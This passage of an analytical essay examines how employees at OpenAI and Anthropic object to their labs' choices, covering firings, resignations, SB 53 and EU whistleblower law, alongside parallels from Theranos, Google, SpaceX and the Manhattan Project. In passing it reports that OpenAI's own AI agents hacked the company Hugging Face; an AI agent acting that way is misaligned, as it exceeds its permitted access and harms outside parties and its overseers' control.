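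OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported an allegation that they shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

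On October 8 the researchers published an open letter denying misconduct. They wrote that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal until the week before (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and worried that it might go back on a recent safety commitment (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it stood by the commitment.

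In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said that before firing him the company had asked whether he and his team were loyal to it. OpenAI denied firing him for raising security concerns.

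Outsiders can't settle either dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had let others share similar things. A lab has good reasons to control information about security failures, but so few people understand these systems that safety researchers also have good reasons to consult people outside the lab. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, colleagues may become more cautious because they don't know exactly what employees were allowed to share.

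### Comparing the cases

| Who objected | To what, and how | Cost to them | What followed | How they used the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Altman's removal; joint threat to leave | Small, thanks to Microsoft's offer | Altman returned | Accused the board of not caring about it |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI's readiness for AGI; resigned and refused to sign | Risked most of his family's wealth | OpenAI dropped its exit terms | Doubted that OpenAI would live up to it |
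| Leike, 2024 | Products before safety; argued inside, then resigned | Left his team, but soon did similar work at Anthropic | OpenAI dissolved the team | Reminded OpenAI of its responsibility to humanity |
| Sharma, 2026 | No named decision; resignation letter | His job | No visible change | Said values were hard to act on |
| Petition signers, 2026 | The pace of AI research; appeal to government | Small, since leaders signed | Labs slowed down briefly, for several reasons | Repeated their leaders' warnings |
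| Coxon, 2026 | The race to superintelligence; resigned on X | Equity he had not yet earned | Colleagues and politicians responded | Rejected the race argument |
| Robinson, 2026 | Trial and error; resigned with an essay | His job | OpenAI promised tighter controls | Asked for the care that the stated risks require |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Their dismissal and its effects; open letter | Had already lost their jobs | OpenAI stood by its decision | Wrote to the bodies that advise on safety and the mission |

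Staff won most clearly when they asked for something the company could grant without slowing down, as when OpenAI changed its exit agreements and took Altman back. Requests to build AI more slowly have had smaller and less certain effects. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after the petition, but it was also investigating the hacks by its own agents, so it is unclear how much the petition contributed. On August 28 it began training a much more powerful model.

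Objectors' options have also changed. In 2024 a researcher who thought OpenAI was careless could move to Anthropic, as Leike and Jeff Wu did. Wu, who had spent six years at OpenAI and worked with Leike's team, has since left Anthropic, and Coxon decided to leave the industry. Someone who leaves the lab with the strongest reputation for caution has no obviously safer competitor to join, so leaving means giving up more, and other labs do not gain a researcher.

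### Equity and belonging

Coxon was about two months short of the six months that Anthropic employees must work before any of their equity vests. His first shares would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic listed on the stock market. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning that AI could kill everyone is unlikely to have been an attempt to raise their value.

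The timing of his exit indirectly fits the theory that equity discourages objections. Someone four months into a job at a lab has less to lose than a colleague with several years of unvested shares, and fewer friends to disappoint. Robinson and Leike spoke out after much longer at OpenAI, but they had probably earned a good deal of equity by then, which would have made them more independent. Equity may restrain people most between these two stages, when they expect a lot of money but don't yet own it.

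Former employees also talked about what people give up by leaving. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that a fellow researcher had asked him who would protect him now that he was a nobody. Coxon said that staying at a lab was a way of coping with powerlessness, because watching the next model train feels safer than not knowing about it. Both remarks fit a vision in which a few companies decide the future. Someone who believes this would see leaving as giving up their only chance to influence that future, however small.

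### Scarce skills and a dropped donation

The best researchers can also put pressure on a lab, because it can't easily replace them. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who publicly challenge their companies' strategies. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. In Hirschman's terms, this is voice backed by the threat of exit. Anthropic's employees can also vote on a few limited matters, but their scarcity probably gives them more influence.

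In late September, Greg Brockman cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, with the company backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. One source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

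An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had debated its policies a lot internally, but that its positions were ultimately based on what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and preferred to shape rules that seemed inevitable. Brockman's donation would have been unpopular in the autumn of 2026 even if his researchers hadn't objected. But he dropped it soon after they complained, and he had more to gain from keeping them than from the donation.

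Few employees have this kind of power. A researcher whom Meta would pay $100 million to hire can criticise her company president's donations on X, but a recruiter or office manager with the same worry cannot. Nor can a safety researcher, because three labs employ most of the specialists in that field. Bargaining power also depends on what a company needs, so researchers who make models more capable may have more of it than those who test them for danger. Coxon was in the first group, as are many of the people labs compete for most fiercely, while the three researchers OpenAI fired worked on safety.

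### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to protect employees of frontier labs specifically. It bars labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The risk must be on the scale of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

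The act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate or act on them. Coxon trained models, had seen no breach and posted on X, so the act would have given him little protection.

Whether SB 53 would protect the three people OpenAI fired depends on whose account is right. If they sent confidential material to an outside safety organisation, it would not, however good their reasons. If OpenAI punished them for raising a catastrophic risk inside the company, they might have a claim. They would first have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

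The European Union gives employees wider protection. Since August 2, 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission has run an anonymous channel for such reports since November 2025. A whistleblower may also go public if the authorities fail to act on a report, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. However, the danger has to involve a breach of EU law, and most frontier researchers work in the United States.

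Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers to regulators or Congress, even when the lab has broken no law, and would stop labs from using contracts to remove that protection. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. When Anthropic went public, however, its staff came under an older federal law that forbids public companies to punish employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud. That law could now protect an employee who reports that the company misled investors about its safeguards.

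### Does the mission silence people or help them object?

Some of these cases fit the prediction that committed employees object inside the lab first and sometimes win. Leike argued for a long time before he left OpenAI, and Kokotajlo also tried to change the company from within. In a clear example of employees being able to hold a lab to its word, Anthropic gave up its non-disparagement clauses because they conflicted with its mission.

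Hubinger and Marks are more ambiguous examples. They could say that AI might kill everyone because Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab that understands this danger. The same statement would have been more of a scandal at a company that promised only abundance. But their statements show less because neither contradicted Anthropic's vision, and an employee who says the danger is great may be supporting the argument for the company's existence. Saying that Anthropic should give up its lead would take more courage, and most of the people who have said something like that had already left.

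The doubts that Vendrov suppressed and the motivated reasoning that Zarkesh noticed only after leaving also fit the prediction that a mission discourages criticism. Wu told New York Magazine that each lab had its own argument for continuing its work. At OpenAI, Wu said, the benefits were so large that people felt they had to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic stressed the risks but needed a story in which its rivals were evil. Either argument gives employees who accept it a reason to dismiss their own objections before raising them.

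When employees criticise a lab only after leaving, that is weak evidence that they kept quiet because of its mission, since people at companies without a grand vision also mostly wait until they leave. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, though Google had never recruited on the promise of saving the world from AI. Contracts, confidentiality and ordinary politeness would also explain much of the delay in criticism from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

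Several former employees say they could object openly but did not change their lab's position. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening carefully, agreeing and then doing nothing. Coxon recalled that people at Anthropic wrote essays arguing with one another and could politely tell a colleague over a video call that the company was about to destroy the world. Employees there called themselves ants and would move to a less interesting job if the mission required it. Vendrov's account of Anthropic is similar.

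A culture in which leaders listen to objections and then reject them could be healthy. The leaders may have better information, and people who lose an argument tend to remember it as one that nobody took seriously. But the culture may also let employees feel that they have done their duty by objecting. Kokotajlo calls the reasoning that keeps them at the lab "moral debt": the lab gathers power now and promises to do good with it later. As long as competitors keep advancing, the lab can put off doing the good it promised.

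Labs could use their own records to show whether they act on dissent or only tolerate it. SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors regular summaries of the concerns employees report and what the company did about them. Labs could also publish how many serious objections they received, how many changed a decision, and how many of the objectors were still there two years later. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether ten public critics are all of a lab's worried employees or one in fifty of them.

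### Should worried employees leave?

On October 8, the day the fired researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". His advice contradicts the reasoning that persuaded Carlsmith to join Anthropic.

Events at OpenAI give some support to the worry that departures weaken those who stay. The company dissolved Leike's team after its leaders left, and dissolved its AGI readiness team when that team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. A later team, meant to keep OpenAI aligned with its mission, lasted 16 months before the company disbanded it and gave its leader the title of "chief futurist", according to The Next Web. But the teams may have lost influence before their leaders left, in which case staying would have achieved little. Brundage went on to found an organisation that aims to audit AI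 companies, because he thinks they should not assess themselves.

Bengio's advice would have a different effect if many people followed it at once. OpenAI can replace one safety researcher, and the loss may even make its next decision easier, but it could not have replaced 700 employees in November 2023. Kokotajlo said that the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had not coordinated and were individually giving up. Two years later, more than a thousand people signed a single petition, but they did not threaten to leave if nothing happened.

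## Earlier technology booms and large projects

Nobody can yet compare the frontier labs' promises with the final result, because the labs are still at work. But telecom companies in the 1990s boom, Theranos, Google, SpaceX and the Manhattan Project all used grand visions to raise money and recruit people long before the labs did. Court records, archives and memoirs show what happened to the money, the recruits and the people who objected.

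People remember these cases because of how they turned out, which makes them a poor guide to the odds. Suppose 100 companies use grand visions to recruit, and three become giants, two collapse in scandal, and 95 close or shrink into ordinary businesses. Someone who studied only the five famous ones would put the chance of becoming a giant at 60 per cent and the chance of collapsing in scandal at 40 per cent, when the true figures are 3 and 2 per cent. The famous cases are more useful for showing how a vision affected particular people and what they did when they stopped believing it.

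### Internet traffic and the telecom boom

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a report saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) found that a footnote cited a telephone interview with someone at J.D. Power, a market research firm, as the source. Odlyzko (2010) wrote in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, that elsewhere in the report the department credited the estimate to UUNet, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, and cited another company's white paper.

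Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratory during the boom, explained that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. Other people turned this into a claim about traffic on the whole internet. Commerce officials repeated that claim in speeches, and executives repeated versions of it to investors. James Crowe, the head of the fibre-optic company Level 3, told financial analysts at a meeting about its third-quarter 2000 results that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He said fibre supply could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. Such a shortage would have made carriers very profitable.

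In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to show that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months, which would mean growing 16-fold each year. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so after six years at that rate it would have carried around 240 million terabytes a month. Even if the world had 500 million internet users, each would have needed to use 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could manage 28,000 bits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

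Internet traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. Over four years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000. Companies were also adding capacity faster than traffic grew. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic grew by 88 per cent a year between 1996 and early 2001 and capacity by 165 per cent, so by the end the link was about a fifth as full as at the start.

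Odlyzko thought the myth had helped inflate telecom shares, and perhaps those of internet companies generally. If the internet was growing 16-fold a year, no price seemed too high for the chance to be first. Anthropic made a similar appeal to investors in its 2023 pitch deck. Odlyzko's evidence about traffic is much stronger than his evidence about share prices. Internet traffic was doubling every year, already faster than growth in any other communications service, and that might have caused a boom without any exaggeration.

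Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their estimates in 1998, well before telecom shares peaked, but most investors ignored them, so nobody had to silence the people who knew better. The best-known insider to object in this period was Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at WorldCom, UUNet's parent company, but her complaint was about the accounts. In 2002 her team found $3.8 billion of improperly recorded expenses, and she reported them to the board's audit committee after the finance chief asked her to delay. The board fired him, and WorldCom went bankrupt within a month.

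### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. She spoke of a world in which nobody would have to say goodbye too soon to someone they loved. According to the US securities regulator, the company raised more than $700 million, and investors valued it at $9 billion. Much of the money came from rich families who did not specialise in medicine. The board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, whose reputations made the story easier to believe.

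The vision also attracted people who helped expose the company. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, George's grandson, joined in 2013, soon after university, because they admired Holmes and her goal. They saw the company's device fail quality checks in the laboratory. Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, as the journalist John Carreyrou later revealed in the *Wall Street Journal*. It kept its departments apart and treated its methods as trade secrets, so few employees could see what was happening across the company.

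Shultz wrote to Holmes about his concerns in April 2014. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung also reported problems to her managers and left that month. A year later, when Theranos suspected Shultz of talking to Carreyrou, its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit. In September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

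Holmes was convicted because she had lied to investors about what Theranos had already achieved. Prosecutors did not have to prove that she disbelieved her own vision. Caring about the mission gave Cheung and Shultz a reason to object, as it did for the zookeepers who watched their managers more closely. But the two were also recent graduates who had worked at Theranos for less than a year, so they had less to lose than senior colleagues.

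### "Don't be evil" at Google

Larry Page and Sergey Brin began their letter to future shareholders in Google's 2004 S-1 with "Google is not a conventional company." Under the heading "Don't be evil", they argued that doing good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long run, even if Google gave up some short-term gains. They also said that talented people came to Google because "we empower them to change the world". Anthropic's founders wrote the same kind of letter 22 years later.

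Google raised about $1.7 billion at a valuation of roughly $23 billion. It was already profitable and growing fast, so the founders' letter to investors probably added little to the price. The letter did help the founders justify keeping control of the company through shares with ten votes each.

In 2018 Google employees used the founders' words to oppose their managers' decision to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter that cited "Don't be evil" and said Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

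Only about one in 20 employees had signed. The Maven contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, which was trivial for a company with more than $100 billion in annual revenue, though some executives had hoped it would lead to much larger deals. As in the successful protests at OpenAI, staff had asked for something that would not slow the main business.

Employees' influence weakened later. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, though a sit-in is more disruptive than signing a letter. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons, a specific rule that employees had won and could hold the company to. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague appealed to the vision of AI as a global competition, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development".

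### SpaceX and Mars

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to settle people on Mars, and the company has used that goal to recruit engineers ever since. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's 2026 share-sale filing gives its mission as making life "multiplanetary" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars".

SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, 2026, after a sale that raised about $75 billion, a record until Anthropic's sale in November. The shares rose 19 per cent that day, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Michigan Public (2026). That was roughly 100 times its annual revenue, according to DW (2026), and it had made a loss the year before. Anthropic's listing price was 16 times revenue based on its latest quarter, but about 240 times its revenue for the whole of 2025.

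The vision has paid off for investors, though nobody has yet been to Mars. In 2011 Musk said that SpaceX would put a person there in 10 years at best and 15 to 20 at worst. Meanwhile, the company built a business launching satellites and selling internet access. CNBC's *From 10% chance of success to $2 trillion market cap* (2026) refers in its title to how unlikely this success once seemed. If those odds were right, nine out of ten companies with the same prospects would have failed, and few people would now remember their promises.

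SpaceX is also no longer a clear example of a vision from outside AI, because it acquired Musk's AI lab, xAI, in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). More than a third of the 41 outside reports the company lists as sources of market data concern AI, chips or data centres, and none has Mars in its title. Some investors may have bought shares because of the same future that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. The success of the share sale also raised confidence in the AI labs' own listings, CNBC reported.

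SpaceX fired eight engineers over an open letter that criticised Musk. A group of employees had circulated it inside the company in June 2022, calling his public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment for us" (quoted in Stephens, 2026, *NLRB drops claim SpaceX engineers were fired for Musk-critical open letter*). They appealed to the company's mission, asking SpaceX to make clear to staff and potential recruits that Musk's messages did not reflect it. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, also appealed to the mission, telling staff that the company had too much critical work to do and no need for "overreaching activism".

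In January 2024 an official of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers who organise, accused SpaceX of illegally interrogating, spying on and punishing employees (Eidelson and Grush, 2024). SpaceX responded by challenging the board's structure as unconstitutional (Labor Relations Update, *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle*, 2026). The board dropped the case on February 9, 2026, without deciding whether SpaceX's dismissals of employees were legal. The National Mediation Board, which handles labour disputes at railways and airlines, had taken the view that SpaceX's engineers fell under its own jurisdiction, and the labour board accepted this. The labour board also signalled that it would stay out of future cases against the company (Bloomberg Government, *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX*, 2026).

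### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed roughly half a million people up to August 1945, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Most of them worked at huge plants in Tennessee and Washington state, where employers did not tell ordinary workers what the plants were for. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, had to tell his recruits more about the purpose of their work.

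Oppenheimer (1954), in *Oppenheimer Replies*, recalled travelling around the country to recruit scientists who already had war work. He asked them to disappear into the New Mexico desert, more or less until the war ended, and live on a military post with restrictions on travel. He relied on their sense of the job's "interest, urgency, and feasibility", and had to convince them that a bomb might be ready in time to affect the war. He wrote that almost everyone knew success would be part of history, and that most of those he talked to came. He was writing to defend his loyalty to the United States, which gave him a reason to stress his colleagues' patriotism.

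Construction workers at the Washington plant left at an average rate of 20 per cent a month. If all of them had been equally likely to leave, only about seven in 100 would have stayed a year. Only 2 per cent of those who resigned complained about wages. Illness, bad conditions and the temporary nature of building work explain much of the turnover, so these figures don't show that workers left because they had no mission.

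The scientists' most urgent reason for building the bomb was the fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that the Germans had made almost no progress. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

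Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, and it makes him look better than his colleagues. His biographer, Brown, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the circumstances of his departure were far more complicated than this "moralistic account", but "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive contradict parts of his story, which is a reason to be careful with his reading of other people's motives too.

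By his account, security officers at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. He showed that much of it was false, but they still ordered him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He agreed to tell people he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, so his colleagues could not learn that he had resigned because the original reason for the project no longer applied. OpenAI's secret exit agreements could have hidden resignations on principle in a similar way.

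The Manhattan Project's leaders did not treat Germany as the obvious target, though the scientists did. In May 1943 a committee of senior officials discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less from a bomb that failed to explode than the Germans would. In *“Always” the target?*, Makhijani (1995) recounts telling Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about this meeting. Bethe was amazed and said the scientists "had no idea of such a decision". Makhijani concedes that the evidence is fragmentary, and the committee was speculating at an early stage. But the scientists had joined for a reason their leaders did not fully share, and secrecy kept them from finding this out.

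The money already spent on the Manhattan Project had also become a reason to continue it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official who soon became secretary of state, warned President Roosevelt that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. AI labs with large bills for computing power face similar pressure to continue.

### The Szilard petition

The physicist Leo Szilard helped to start the American bomb programme in 1939 by drafting a letter to Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In July 1945 he organised a petition, signed by him and 69 colleagues in Chicago, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) explained that the signers had feared a nuclear attack on America, and that Germany's defeat had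 removed this danger. They did not ask Truman to stop the project, and they accepted that bombing might be an effective way to fight.

Szilard also sent the petition to other sites. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Teller considered circulating it at Los Alamos but later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, arguing that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". Howard Gest, a chemist who had signed a version at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, searched the archives decades later. His paper *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* reports about 150 signatures on three versions.

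Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, which gave General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, a chance to delay it. It reached the War Department on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and an official filed it away. Gest found no sign that Truman ever saw it. After the war Groves had the petition classified as secret, and it stayed that way until 1958. An officer told Szilard that Groves probably did not want readers to think there had been dissent in the project.

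Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, also counted dissent as support for using the bomb. In a poll of scientists in Chicago, 15 per cent wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols combined the two groups and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan. But 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first, if the 46 per cent are grouped with those who preferred a demonstration in the United States.

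Officials later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't prove it.

### How well the parallels hold

| Case | Closest resemblance to AI labs | Where the parallel fails |
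|---|---|---|
| Telecom boom | Huge investment based on forecasts of demand | Labs' revenue has so far exceeded most forecasts |
| Theranos | Idealistic recruits and strict secrecy | Anyone can try a lab's released models, but outsiders could not test the Theranos device |
| Google | Staff used the company's own words to object | Project Maven was a side contract, whereas slowing AI development would affect a lab's main business |
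| SpaceX | Nearer products pay for a distant goal, and founders keep control | If SpaceX never reaches Mars, few outsiders will suffer |
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a rival justified building something dangerous | The government ran it in wartime, while lab employees can resign and speak in public |

Many of the telecom investors were right that the internet would change the world but lost their money because they overestimated how fast it would grow. A lab could make the same mistake. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year when the company listed. That figure will reach $544 billion in three years if it doubles every year, but $230 billion if it grows by 50 per cent a year. The slower growth would still be a great success, but a company that had ordered chips for the faster growth might not be able to pay for them. Those chips would also lose value within several years,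 whereas telecom companies could still use their spare fibre a decade later.

The comparison with Theranos is least fair for claims about capability. Customers use the labs' models every day, and a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the company whose AI found it. The comparison is better for claims about safety, especially the safety of models that a lab uses only internally. Cheung could write to an agency that had the power to inspect the laboratory and an accepted standard for accurate blood tests. An AI researcher who doubts that her lab can control a future superintelligence has no such standard to cite. Anthropic's outside evaluators may help, but they have access only because the company agreed to it.

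The Manhattan Project is the closest parallel to the race argument, because its scientists feared both the weapon and the enemy who might get it first. They had one main rival, Germany, and Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that it had abandoned its bomb program. AI labs have several rivals, and the most important one can change. OpenAI's founders feared Google, while labs now also warn about authoritarian states. If one rival gave up, a lab could point to another, so its employees might never have as clear a reason to leave as Rotblat did. An employee who joined because of the race could guard against this by writing down in advance what would change her mind, such as a slowdown by all the leading labs that outsiders could verify.

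Labs also know more about their rivals than the Los Alamos scientists knew about Germany. They can test competitors' products within hours of release, and researchers move between companies. But they can't easily see how carefully a rival handles its unreleased models, which matters most to the race argument. The Los Alamos scientists had little information about the German programme and greatly overestimated it, and labs could similarly overestimate one another's recklessness.

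The famous cases may also make objectors look wiser than they usually are. People remember Cheung and Shultz because Theranos was a fraud. They have mostly forgotten employees who raised equally sincere alarms at companies that turned out to be sound, so these stories do not show how often a worried employee is right.
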